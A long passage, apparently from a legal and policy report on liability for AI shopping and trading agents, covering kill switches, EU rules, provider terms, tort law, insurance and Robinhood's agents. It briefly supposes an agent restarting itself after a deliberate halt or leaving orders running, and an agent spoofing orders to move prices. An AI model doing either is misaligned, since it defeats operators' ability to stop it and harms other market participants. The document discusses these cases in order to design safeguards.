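| 20 minutes | $204 million | $256 million | $2.96 billion |
| 45 minutes (actual) | $460 million | None | $6.65 billion |

The real losses would not have built up this evenly, because they depended on the prices at which Knight could close its positions. Knight's failed repair also spread the fault to seven more servers partway through, so trading probably sped up. If it did, an early stop would have saved more than the table shows. Even a switch pressed after 20 minutes, which is slow for a trading floor, would probably have saved more than half the money.

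### What a switch leaves behind

Knight would still have had to deal with the positions in the last column. Its completed trades were binding, and many were short sales, meaning Knight had sold shares it didn't own and had to find them before delivery. The SEC found that Knight had not arranged to borrow these shares. After pressing a kill switch, a firm in this situation has to keep trading, carefully and probably by hand, to close the positions the program opened.

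Pressing the switch can also make a position riskier. Suppose an agent buys 4,000 shares at $12 and places an order to sell them if the price falls to $11. The kill switch cancels the sell order because it is still open. If the price then drops to $9, the firm has lost $12,000 instead of the $4,000 it would have lost by selling at $11. The European Commission's regulation therefore requires firms to plan how to manage outstanding orders and positions after a shutdown, and to be able to shut down without disrupting the market.

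Other traders may also depend on the program. The CFTC's chairman listed the sudden loss of a market-maker's orders among the disruptions that exchanges should guard against. The absurd trades in *Quoine*, for example, began after a quoting program stopped posting offers.

Stopping an agent partway through ordinary purchases can also leave people stranded. If Wagman's family had stopped their agent after it booked the nonrefundable flights but before it booked a hotel, they would have had flights for the wrong weekend and nowhere to stay. That might still have been better than letting it book a bad hotel, but someone would have had to check which bookings it had completed. A stop function for a purchasing agent should therefore preserve the agent's records and list what it has bought, what is pending and what it was about to buy.

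### Stop functions in EU technology law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The Act does not define a safe state. A machine may be safe once it stops moving, but stopping an agent halfway through a set of linked purchases may leave the buyer committed to some of them without the rest.

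The duty applies only to high-risk systems. These include AI used for certain listed purposes, such as screening job applicants or judging whether a person is creditworthy, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. The list does not include buying supplies or trading shares, so Article 14 does not cover the filter agent. It can cover an agent that screens job applicants, even if that agent never spends money.

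Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The EU's Data Act has a rule for stopping smart contracts that are used to share data. Smart contracts are programs that carry out an agreement automatically, often on a blockchain. DATUREX's *Art. 36 Data Act* reproduces the rule, which requires "safe termination and interruption": vendors must make sure that someone can stop the program from carrying out further transactions. The rule would not help a firm whose smart contract paid for 4,000 filters, because that contract was for a purchase and not for sharing data.

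The Data Act's requirements for smart contracts may not last, because the European Commission has proposed removing them, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus Proposal*. Frankfurt School's *Positions on individual provisions* (2026) supports the deletion and calls the requirements impracticable. In June, a draft committee opinion in the European Parliament (2026) still treated the deletion as a proposal. Negotiations over the Data Act continued in July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, so the requirements were still in force then.

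Many people use smart contracts because neither side can stop them once they start. A seller who can stop the contract might do so whenever the price moves against them, and the buyer would lose the certainty that made the contract attractive. A neutral third party could hold the kill switch, but then both sides would have to trust that party.

### Who presses it, and when

Trading law gives several organisations the power to stop a trading program. A purchasing agent could also have several kill switches, each stopping something different. The user can halt its own agent, the platform can halt every agent that shares a fault, the card issuer can refuse further payments, and the supplier can reject orders it hasn't yet accepted. If a new version of the model starts adding zeros to orders for thousands of users, the platform can probably act fastest, but it may also earn fees from the sales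 it would be stopping.

Whoever holds the switch needs permission to use it without a long discussion. Citigroup's monitoring staff spent the critical minutes in 2022 calling other desks and reading the news. An employee who expects a reprimand for a false alarm will also hesitate. The filter firm could adopt a written rule that anyone on duty may stop the agent if it spends more than $10,000 in an hour, and that nobody will be blamed if the spending turns out to be legitimate. A false alarm at 2 a.m. would delay some filters by a few hours, which is less harmful than an unwanted order for 4,000. Stopping a busy trading desk by mistake can cost far more than that delay.

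The signal should not depend on the agent's own reports. The agent that missed its supplier's confirmations and reordered every minute would have reported only that its orders kept failing. The European Commission's regulation requires trading firms to compare their own logs with the records of exchanges and brokers, in real time if those records arrive in real time. The filter firm's software could similarly compare the agent's log with the supplier's order history, and it would find the duplicates after the second order.

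An automatic switch can act on such a signal without waiting for a person. It will sometimes stop an agent that is working properly, so a person should decide when to restart it. If the agent can restart itself, the switch does little more than pause it.

The switch also has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. An agent with broad access to the firm's computers might treat a deliberate halt as a technical fault and restart the process. It may also have scheduled orders or started other programs that keep running after it stops. Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes FINRA's view that autonomous AI agents may require new forms of oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems. A block at the card issuer or in the supplier's ordering system is safer than one in the agent's instructions, provided the agent has no credentials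 to lift it.

### The filter order

None of this would have saved the firm from the order for 4,000 filters. The agent placed the order at 2 a.m. and the supplier's software accepted it within seconds, after which it could no longer be cancelled. Staff who pressed a kill switch at 9 a.m. could prevent another order but could not undo this one. Stopping a pending bank transfer would only delay the payment, because the contract would still be binding.

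A switch is far more useful against the agent that orders 400 filters every minute. If someone received an alert at 2:05 and stopped the agent just before 2:10, the agent would have placed ten orders worth $48,000 instead of 420 worth $2,016,000. The switch would have saved $1,968,000, although the firm would still have to deal with the first ten orders.

The switch would be useful for a single large order only if the firm delayed that order. Its purchasing system could hold any order above 1,000 units until 9:30 a.m. before sending it to the supplier. Staff arriving at 9 would then have half an hour to cancel the 4,000 filters without asking anyone's permission. The firm would risk losing the stock to another buyer overnight, which is usually acceptable for filters but rarely for shares.

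## Claims against the developer, the platform or the seller

If the firm has to keep and pay for all 4,000 filters, it can still try to recover the $43,200 excess from whoever caused the mistake, probably starting with the company that provided the agent. If the firm can resell the surplus for $14,400, its claim falls to $28,800, because courts don't compensate a loss that the claimant could reasonably have avoided.

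### What providers promise

To win a claim for breach of contract, the firm has to prove that the provider broke a promise and that the breach caused its loss. It usually doesn't have to prove carelessness, but finding a broken promise is difficult because providers promise very little.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on the day the company launched ChatGPT Wallet, make users "responsible for transactions made on your behalf". Users must also set appropriate limits, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to their bank or payment provider. A user who gives an agent a card with a $50,000 limit and leaves it unmonitored overnight may therefore also have broken the terms.

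Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) similarly make US users responsible for everything the company's software does on their behalf. The terms warn that these actions may not work as intended and tell users not to rely on them without checking. Following that advice would make it difficult to let an agent buy things unattended, such as overnight.

Even a customer who proves a breach faces a cap on damages. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) limit its liability to US consumers to $100 or a year's fees for the service, whichever is greater. The research project Loyal Agents surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that all four left most of the risk with users. For a consumer who has paid $20 a month for a year, or a firm that has paid $500 a month, the caps work out as follows:

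| Terms | Cap on damages | Most the customer could recover |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, US consumers | 12 months' fees or $100 | $240 |
| Anthropic, US consumers | 6 months' fees or $100 | $120 |
| Google, consumers | 12 months' fees or $200 | $240 |
| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025) | 12 months' fees | $6,000 |

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement, since revised, contains one useful promise, that the service will match its documentation "in all material respects". If the documentation says the agent never exceeds a quantity set by the user, an order for 4,000 units when the user set a lower limit breaks that promise, but not if the documentation warns that the agent can get quantities wrong.

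The firm could then recover at most $6,000 of its $43,200, and OpenAI would dispute even that. The agreement excludes "indirect" and "consequential" losses, and OpenAI could argue that money spent on filters is a consequence of the faulty service and not part of the service's value. Neither limit applies to gross negligence, which means a serious disregard of an obvious risk. The firm might prove gross negligence if OpenAI knew an update was adding zeros to orders and left it running for a week. For test versions of a product, though, the agreement excludes all liability.

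If the firm bought its agent from a purchasing platform that runs on OpenAI's model, it would sue the platform under the platform's own terms. If it sued OpenAI instead, the platform might have to reimburse OpenAI, because OpenAI's business customers promise to cover claims by outsiders over the applications they build. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects many early disputes over AI agents to be between businesses and their vendors. A large customer can negotiate for the vendor to cover losses from unauthorised actions, but a firm that spends $500 a month probably can't.

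Small claims are also expensive to bring. OpenAI's US consumers agree to arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days, and they give up class actions, though they can still use a small-claims court. If a faulty update cost 10,000 shoppers $432 each, their losses would total $4.32 million, but each would need to bring an individual claim, and few people would do that to recover $240.

### When a disclaimer fails

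European consumers have more protection, because a provider can't exclude some of their rights. The European Economic Area version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (September 2025) caps liability at €100 or six months' fees, except where the law forbids a cap. The terms specifically preserve the consumer's right to a service that is of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described.

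A shopper whose AI agent orders 40 filters instead of the 4 she asked for could argue that the agent isn't fit for purpose. Anthropic would reply that it had warned her about errors. If she wins, EU law on digital services entitles her to a working service, a lower price or, for a serious fault, cancellation. These remedies apply to her €20 subscription. Her country's rules on damages determine whether she can also recover the €432 she spent on surplus filters.

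A consumer can also invoke the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, under which a standard term isn't binding if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties. A court might well find such an imbalance if a company controls how an agent works and advertises it as able to shop unattended, but makes the customer pay for all its mistakes. A term that makes customers pay for mistakes caused by their own ambiguous instructions would be harder to challenge.

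The filter firm can't use that directive. But if English law governs its contract, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 generally requires a liability cap in a supplier's standard terms to be reasonable, even when the customer is a business. The court would consider the parties' bargaining power and whether the supplier could have insured against the loss. US courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, but they seldom do so for a business that could have bought elsewhere.

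Misleading advertising gives customers a claim that depends less on the contract. Most US states let consumers sue over deceptive business practices, and some of these laws also protect businesses. EU consumers can also seek compensation for misleading marketing. The customer has to identify a false or misleading statement and generally has to connect it to the loss. Advertising that an agent "never exceeds your limits" would expose the provider to a claim if the agent exceeded them, but merely calling it "helpful" would not. If the firm bought the agent because of the false statement, it might recover the full $43,200, and a cap in the contract may not protect a provider that lied.

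### Negligence and purely financial loss

In a negligence claim, the firm has to prove that the provider owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused its loss. It might show that the provider skipped an obvious test, such as checking whether the agent kept to the quantity in an instruction. But the claim would usually fail in the US because the firm has lost only money.

Under the economic loss rule, US courts generally don't allow negligence claims for financial loss unless the claimant also suffered an injury or damage to property. The rule would generally bar a negligence claim over the filter order, which caused only financial loss. If a warehouse agent drives a forklift into the firm's shelves, the firm can claim for the shelves and for the business it loses while repairing them.

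The rule rests on the idea that people who have a contract should rely on it. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2022), the California Supreme Court rejected a homeowner's claim that the bank had negligently handled his requests to change the terms of his loan before his home was sold. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye explained that such claims would disrupt the arrangements parties had made for themselves and make contracts less reliable. The law firm Horvitz & Levy summarises the decision as holding that a party can't recover purely economic losses for the careless performance of a contract.

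This reasoning is more persuasive for two companies that negotiated a price and a cap than for a shopper who clicked "I agree". *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) treats people who choose to rely on an agent separately from outsiders it harms. The filter supplier is an outsider that had no chance to negotiate with the provider over money it might lose if the firm lawfully cancels the order. But US courts are generally reluctant to let outsiders also recover purely financial losses, because one mistake can cost a great many people money.

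Fraud is an exception. In *Rattagan*, a later decision discussed in Freeman Mathis & Gary's *California Supreme Court Clarifies Economic Loss Rule*, the same court allowed some claims for deliberate concealment between contracting parties. The claim must rest on a duty independent of the contract and involve a risk that the parties didn't reasonably contemplate when they made the contract. A provider that secretly programmed its agent to inflate orders for a commission would be far more exposed than one whose agent made a mistake.

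Some scholars want to change the rule for AI. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, notes that flawed software costs businesses and consumers millions of dollars a year, yet tort law generally doesn't make developers pay for the economic harm. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would extend the duty of care to economic injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. That would help the victim of an agent that lied to obtain money, but probably not a firm whose agent entered the wrong amount by mistake.

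Ramakrishnan also proposes borrowing the "malfunction doctrine" from product liability, under which a court can sometimes infer a defect from how a product failed. Without such an inference, the firm may have to find an error in the design or training of a model that even its developer can't fully explain.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, separates cases in which the agent was purely a tool from those in which it planned with the user or drifted on its own. Ordinary rules on defects and warnings would still govern the tool cases. The distinction could be useful for a long task in which the user and the agent revise the plan together, but it wouldn't be easy to apply to the filter order. An agent that orders 4,000 filters instead of 400 may have drifted from its instructions, or it may simply be a faulty tool.

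### Product liability

Product liability lets a claimant recover from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) rewrote the bloc's rules to cover software, including AI systems and programs that run on a remote server. It treats the developer as a manufacturer but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

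The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. An agent that went on sale in the EU in September therefore falls under the previous directive, from 1985, though it may count as a new product if it is substantially changed later.

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the product is affected by its ability to keep learning. A manufacturer can't use its terms to avoid liability, and it doesn't owe less because an outsider exploited a security weakness in the product. If a malicious web page tricks a defective agent, the developer can't avoid the claim by blaming a fraudster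 who can't be found.

But the directive compensates only these kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself or property used only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use professionally

The directive does not cover the loss from a bad purchase. Its recitals, which explain its purpose, state that pure economic loss should not by itself lead to liability. The filter firm would recover nothing, both because its loss is purely economic and because only human beings can claim. The shopper with 40 filters can claim in principle, but she has lost only money.

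The directive could still cover some purchases that go badly wrong. If an agent buys a charger with the wrong voltage and it burns down the user's kitchen, the user could argue that a defect in the agent caused the fire and claim for the damage, though the developer would dispute whether choosing a charger was a matter of the agent's safety. If an agent deleted a family's photographs while tidying up its booking files, the family could claim the cost of restoring them, but not the cost of the flights booked for the wrong weekend.

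Claimants in the US might argue that an agent is defectively designed because it lacks safeguards or doesn't ask for approval before a high-stakes action. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, courts would probably ask whether a safer design was feasible. A safer design was feasible for the filter order, since a provider could make its agent ask before buying ten times the requested quantity. Claimants could also sue over inadequate warnings. But the economic loss rule generally applies to product liability too, so the firm that bought the filters would probably recover none of its $43,200.

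### Blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred providers from answering any of these claims by saying that the agent acted on its own. The governor signed the law, AB 316, in October 2025, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Under section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

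AB 316 probably changes few outcomes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had used the defence successfully. Claimants must still prove every part of their case, so the law doesn't help the firm get past the economic loss rule.

Business groups worried that the bill would stop defendants from presenting relevant evidence about an AI system. The final law allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A developer can't argue that the agent alone chose to buy 4,000 filters, but it can argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen the error. The two arguments can sound very similar, and courts will have to distinguish between them.

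The developer can also point out that the firm set no cap. If a court allowed the claim and held the firm 40% responsible, the firm would recover $25,920. AB 316 also applies to users, so if someone sues the firm over harm its agent caused, the firm can't use the agent's autonomy as a defense.

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove. Under it, courts could have ordered providers of high-risk AI to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

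The proposal would not have created a new right to compensation for financial loss. Claimants would still have relied on national laws, which differ widely. French law is relatively open to claims for financial loss caused by fault, while German law is much more restrictive. The presumption might therefore have helped a firm in France, but a firm in Germany might have had no claim to apply it to.

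### When the seller's agent misleads the buyer

The firm has a much better claim if the supplier caused the mistake. Suppose the supplier's sales agent says the minimum order is 4,000 when there is no minimum, so the firm's agent orders 4,000. The firm can argue misrepresentation, meaning that a false statement of fact led it into the contract. If it wins, it can usually return the filters and recover the full $48,000, though it would have to buy its 400 filters elsewhere.

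To prove fraud, the firm would need to show that the supplier knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was. That is difficult if the sales agent invented the minimum without its manager's knowledge. Even without fraud, courts can often undo a contract over an innocent false statement if it was important enough, and a careless one can also lead to damages. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada had to pay $812.02 in damages and fees over its chatbot's mistake, although nobody at the airline had meant to mislead the customer.

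The buyer must also have relied on the statement. If the firm's agent acts as its tool, the agent's reliance should count as the firm's, just as its order does. The supplier might argue that software could easily have checked the claim. The tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, that a grieving customer should have followed a link to the correct policy. But a court might expect more of an agent that can compare 50 web pages in a few seconds.

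The family's claim against the airline is weaker. If the airline's agent openly stated that the new fare excluded checked bags, its offer was worse but not false. The family would have a case if the agent had said the new fare had the same conditions. European consumer law also prohibits hiding important information, but courts usually judge this by its effect on an average consumer and have yet to settle how to apply that standard when only software reads the offer. A seller shouldn't escape liability by putting a key condition where people would notice it but shopping agents routinely miss it.

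### Placing the loss on whoever can prevent it

Because the existing claims leave so much of the loss with users, Wagman's test of who could have prevented a mistake most cheaply is appealing. A party that has to pay for mistakes will spend on prevention as long as it costs less than the losses it avoids. For example, if a $1 million quantity check would prevent $5 million of mistaken orders, a provider that pays for those mistakes has good reason to build it. Without liability, the provider might leave the check out and let users lose the $5 million.

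Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, thinks the developer or adviser may well be the party that can prevent careless advice or failed execution by financial and legal AI at the lowest cost. An article in Lawfare also looks at the incentives liability creates, but concludes that existing negligence and product-liability rules could work for AI agents with some targeted changes. For mistakes that cause only financial loss, those changes would have to include one to the economic loss rule.

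Wagman points to the card industry's chip liability shift as a model. Criminals could easily copy a card's magnetic stripe, but a chip was much harder to counterfeit. The card networks made whichever party had not adopted chips bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. The main US change took effect in October 2015. It gave stores a reason to buy chip readers, because a store that swiped a chip card for lack of a reader could have to pay for fraud that the card's issuer would previously have covered.

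A similar rule for agents could depend on who supports signed mandates. If the firm's provider sent a mandate for 400 filters and the supplier's checkout didn't verify it, the supplier would bear the $43,200. If the provider never created a mandate, the provider would bear it. Neither side would need to prove what a reasonable company would have done.

The chip rule worked partly because it covered a narrow problem and anyone could check whether a store had a chip reader. Agents make mistakes for which no such check would settle who is liable. For example, the family's signed mandate might correctly allow $5,000 for a holiday but omit the dates. The family could have specified the weekend, the provider could have made the agent ask, and the airline could have offered a short cancellation period. Making one of them pay the whole cost would weaken the others' reasons to take such precautions.

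Users might also become careless. If the provider had to repay every unwanted purchase, the filter firm would have little reason to set a cap or write clear instructions. Careful users would pay for other people's mistakes through higher subscription fees.

These are good reasons to share the loss, but they don't justify making the user bear all of it. For example, a provider could pay 80% of the cost of exceeding a recorded limit. On the filter order, the provider would pay $34,560 and the firm $8,640. The firm's share would still be large enough to make most small firms set a cap.

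### A duty of loyalty

A provider can harm its user without making a mistake, for instance by steering purchases towards sellers that pay it. Wagman notes that OpenAI took no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, but warns that business models change. Once a platform earns fees or advertising money from sellers, it has a conflict of interest that the user can't see. Financial regulators addressed a similar problem by requiring brokers and advisers to disclose conflicts and act in the customer's best interest. Wagman wants enforceable standards for shopping agents too.

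None of the four sets of consumer terms that Loyal Agents surveyed expressly promised loyalty to users. In their business terms, OpenAI and xAI go further and deny that they are the customer's agent. But a court may disregard that denial. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz points to *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a US court allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that a provider of AI screening tools had acted as an agent of the employers using them. The case concerned job applicants, and it doesn't establish that a shopping platform owes its users loyalty.

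A duty of loyalty would help the filter firm only if the agent's error served someone else's interests. A simple misreading would instead breach a separate duty of care. If the platform earned a 3% fee on the order, it received $1,440. Agency law often makes a disloyal agent hand over a secret commission even if the principal lost nothing, so the firm might recover that sum. The firm would recover the $43,200 only if it showed that the conflict of interest caused the larger order.

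Loyal Agents proposes that providers voluntarily accept defined duties, such as disclosing conflicts of interest or confirming certain actions. A company that builds a shopping agent on someone else's model could accept these duties even if the model's developer refuses. It could charge more for the service, and customers could compare providers' promises as well as their prices.

### Insurance

The firm could insure against its agent's mistakes, but an ordinary business policy may not cover them. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and property damage that a business causes to others. Crime insurance covers theft and some kinds of fraud, so it might pay if a criminal tricked the agent, but not if the agent misread a number. Cyber insurance usually covers attacks and some system failures. If the agent orders the wrong quantity without any system failure, the loss doesn't fit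 easily into any of these policies.

Some insurers are also excluding AI-related claims. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The exclusions matter more to a business whose chatbot defames someone than to the filter firm, whose loss a general liability policy wouldn't cover anyway.

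In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, for claims against businesses whose AI tools perform badly. That could suit a supplier whose sales agent misleads customers, but not the filter firm, which has to pay the agreed price for goods it received and isn't being sued for damages. A provider's own professional insurance won't make up the firm's loss either, because it generally pays only what the provider legally owes, which the provider's terms may cap at $6,000.

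Wagman expects clearer liability rules to create an insurance market, because insurers can price a risk once they know who bears it. If one filter order in 10,000 went wrong by $43,200, the expected loss would be $4.32 an order, less than 0.1% of the $4,800 price. The premium would be higher than that, and an insurer would worry that one faulty update could cause thousands of claims on the same night. It could limit what it pays for any single fault, make the firm bear the first $5,000 of each loss, and refuse to cover an agent without an enforced quantity limit.

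## Who answers for an agent that a customer connects to a broker

An AI agent needs a broker to buy shares, and brokers owe their customers duties that ordinary sellers don't. Those duties developed around customers who either made their own decisions or took a broker's advice. When a customer connects an agent, the broker may supply only the account, while an AI company supplies the model and the customer gives the instruction, so each can blame the other two for a bad trade.

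### Robinhood's two products

On 27 May 2026, Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own agents. A customer can connect an agent such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI systems use outside services. The agent trades from a separate account that the customer must fund. According to Robinhood (2026), the customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap.

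The separate account is the best of these safeguards because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions. Suppose a customer tells her agent to buy 400 shares at $12 and it tries to buy 4,000. The order fails if the account holds $5,000 and can't borrow, but probably goes through if it holds $50,000. Even then, the mistake should cost less than it would with filters, because she can sell the extra 3,600 shares once she notices. If the price has fallen by 50 cents by then, she loses $1,800 on them.

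The account limits what the agent can spend, but the agent can still read the balances, holdings, order history and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. Someone who gives an agent $500 to trade may also be showing an AI company the details of a $300,000 portfolio.

Robinhood launched a credit card for agents on the same day. The cardholder sets a spending limit and can choose to approve each purchase. Robinhood promised less for connected trading agents, which preview orders "when appropriate" and can trade without confirmation if the customer has told them not to ask.

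On 29 September, Robinhood announced agents built into its app. The customer names the agent, chooses a model and types a strategy in plain English. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of the broker's roughly 29 million customers would have access from that week, though Robinhood described the agents in its announcement as "coming soon" to eligible US customers. Over 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for connected agents, according to Robinhood (2026), and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account each day, most of them presumably lookups such as price checks.

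Customers can limit how much a built-in agent trades at a time, and the agent asks for approval of each trade unless they turn that setting off. Robinhood plans a feature called Loops, which repeats a strategy around the clock and can look for opportunities while the customer sleeps. Many customers will have a reason to turn the approval setting off, because they can't approve trades while they're asleep.

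### Whose agent is it?

In its terms for connected agents, Robinhood treats every investment decision as the customer's and makes the customer "assume all risk" for the agent's orders. It also says it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents". These terms are mostly fair, because the customer chose the agent and Robinhood does not control the model.

The built-in agent is much harder to call a third party's tool. Robinhood selects the models on offer, supplies the tools and puts the agent in its own app. It also influences which model customers choose by making OpenAI's lower-end GPT-6 Luna free until the end of the year while charging for the others. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* advertises an agent that comes ready to review a customer's portfolio and trade, but the disclosures on the same page describe a third-party agent that Robinhood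 doesn't control or supervise. The company appears to have carried them over from the earlier product.

Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, the terms for employees who tested the built-in agent, was more accurate. It called the agent "a first-party experience powered by a third-party large language model". Robinhood ran the tools and the interface, and logged every prompt, answer and action. The agreement still held testers responsible for every trade the agent made without their approval. Turning the agent off didn't cancel orders that Robinhood had already received.

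Those terms covered only the test. Robinhood's *Disclosure Library* lists no separate agreement for the public version, but it does list one for another assistant, Cortex, which can also carry out some transactions. In that agreement, Robinhood describes Cortex as "owned and offered by" its parent company.

### Duties the customer can and can't change

The Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act or the rules under it. Robinhood's terms can therefore help decide who pays for a bad trade, but they can't excuse the company from checks that the law requires. The customer's choice of agent can still matter, because some duties arise only when the broker takes a specific action, such as recommending a share.

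**Market access.** The checks under Rule 15c3-5 apply to every order, whichever agent sent it. If Robinhood passes the order to another broker that has access to the exchange, that broker must run them. Agents may require stricter limits, since a broker's limits have to suit its business. A limit on repeated orders that works for people entering orders on their phones may be too loose for the built-in agent, which employees could set to run as often as once a minute.

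FINRA requires brokers to supervise their staff and lines of business. An agent that a customer connects isn't on the staff, so Robinhood probably doesn't have to supervise how it reasons, but it must still supervise the connection it built and watch the resulting orders for manipulation. For its own built-in agent, choosing the models and testing the tools are part of Robinhood's business. If an update to one of those tools turned "400" into "4,000", Robinhood would struggle to argue that the customer made the mistake.

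A broker's duty of **best execution** requires it to use reasonable diligence to get the best price available for a customer's order. That includes orders placed by an agent, but the duty doesn't require the broker to judge whether an order is wise. Robinhood lets customers trade hundreds of shares and funds overnight, when there are fewer buyers and sellers. Suppose an agent orders 400 shares at 2 a.m., offering up to $12.30 each, and the best available price is $12.25. Robinhood meets this duty if it fills the order at $12.25, even if the shares cost $12 when the main market opens and the customer would have saved $100 by waiting.

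Brokers must keep a record of each order, including its terms and the time they received it. If a connected agent ordered 4,000 shares when the customer had asked for 400, that record would show the order but not the customer's instruction, which may exist only in their conversation with ChatGPT. When Robinhood launched the connection, it promised that support staff could review what a customer had asked the agent to do and what the agent did. It didn't explain how they would see a conversation on another company's service, and the promise seems to conflict with the statement that Robinhood doesn't monitor or audit these agents. A customer with a built-in agent could more easily show what they asked for if Robinhood keeps the same logs it kept during the test.

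Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule, requires brokers to put a retail customer's interests ahead of their own when they recommend a trade or an investment strategy. It doesn't apply if the broker only carries out orders, so who chose the agent matters most. A connected agent may well recommend a share, but Robinhood didn't choose the agent and classes the account as self-directed. The customer is probably in the same position as someone who trades on a tip from a newspaper.

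Whether a built-in agent makes a recommendation depends on the instruction. If the customer says "Buy $200 of Ford stock," the agent has nothing to recommend. An agent told to look for opportunities overnight has to choose the shares itself, and it can use the customer's portfolio to do so. Regulators have long treated that kind of tailoring as a sign of a recommendation. Roberts reports that Robinhood doesn't consider hosting an agent to be giving advice, and that it likens acting on an agent's suggestions to asking the internet or a friend. But unlike a typical friend, Robinhood gains when the customer trades more, because market makers pay it for its customers' orders.

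Turning off approvals could mean that the agent's work no longer counts as brokerage. Brokers are exempt from the Investment Advisers Act only if their advice is incidental to their brokerage business and they charge nothing extra for it. In 2019 the SEC took the position that unlimited discretion to trade a customer's account isn't incidental. Robinhood could reply that the customer sets the strategy and the agent only carries it out. That argument is convincing for an instruction like "buy $100 whenever the price falls 2%", but not for "find me something good". The Robinhood group already owns a registered adviser that manages customers' portfolios, and it would be odd if an adviser's duties didn't apply to similar work done by software in the brokerage app.

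### When a developer might have to register

Under the same Act, an adviser is a person or company in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, say this could be the developer, the platform that deploys the agent or the firm that licenses it to users. They think the SEC may decide case by case through enforcement, followed by years of litigation.

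The developer of a general-purpose model has the best argument against registering as an investment adviser. It sells access to software that drafts letters and plans holidays as well as picking shares, and the customer connected that software to a broker. The argument is much weaker for a company that sells a stock-picking agent. Publishers of investment commentary don't have to register, but in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court relied on the advice being impersonal. An agent that reads a customer's portfolio before suggesting a trade gives personal advice.

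Robinhood's new Agent Apps make it harder to identify the adviser. The apps are subscriptions to outside companies' data. One, for $10 a month, shows whether options are overpriced or underpriced. If every subscriber sees the same figures, the seller resembles a publisher. The advice becomes personal only when the agent combines those figures with the customer's holdings, using another company's model inside Robinhood's app. The data seller, the model provider and Robinhood can each plausibly claim that they didn't advise anyone.

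A developer might instead have to register as a broker if it is in the business of carrying out securities transactions for others. Courts consider, among other things, whether a company finds investors, handles their money or earns a commission. A developer that charges for computing and passes orders to Robinhood does little of this. A developer that took 0.1% of the value of each trade would look much more like a broker. If its agent mistakenly bought 4,000 shares at $12 instead of the 400 the customer wanted, the developer would also earn $48 instead of $4.80.

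Registration wouldn't necessarily get customers their money back. Registered advisers must put their clients first, disclose conflicts of interest and keep records that the SEC can inspect. But in *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients suing under the Investment Advisers Act can cancel the advisory contract and recover their fees, but not their investment losses. A customer who paid an unregistered developer $20 a month for a year and lost $20,000 on its agent's trades might recover $240. She would need another claim, such as breach of contract, to recover the rest.

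### Manipulation that nobody planned

Spoofing means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can trade on it, usually to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Suppose a customer who owns 4,000 shares in a small company tells her agent to buy another 400 as cheaply as possible. The agent offers her 4,000 shares for sale slightly above the market price. Other traders take this for heavy selling and lower their prices from $12 to $11.80. The agent buys the 400 shares, saving her $80, and cancels the offer.

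A person who did this deliberately could face prosecution, but the customer only wanted a low price and the developer never thought about her shares. US futures law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel, and the CFTC's main rule against manipulative schemes requires intentional or reckless conduct. Fraud rules for shares also require a guilty state of mind. The Husch Blackwell lawyers note that the CFTC has consistently held firms responsible for algorithmic trading, but say it is unclear how those cases apply to a system that places and withdraws orders on its own logic.

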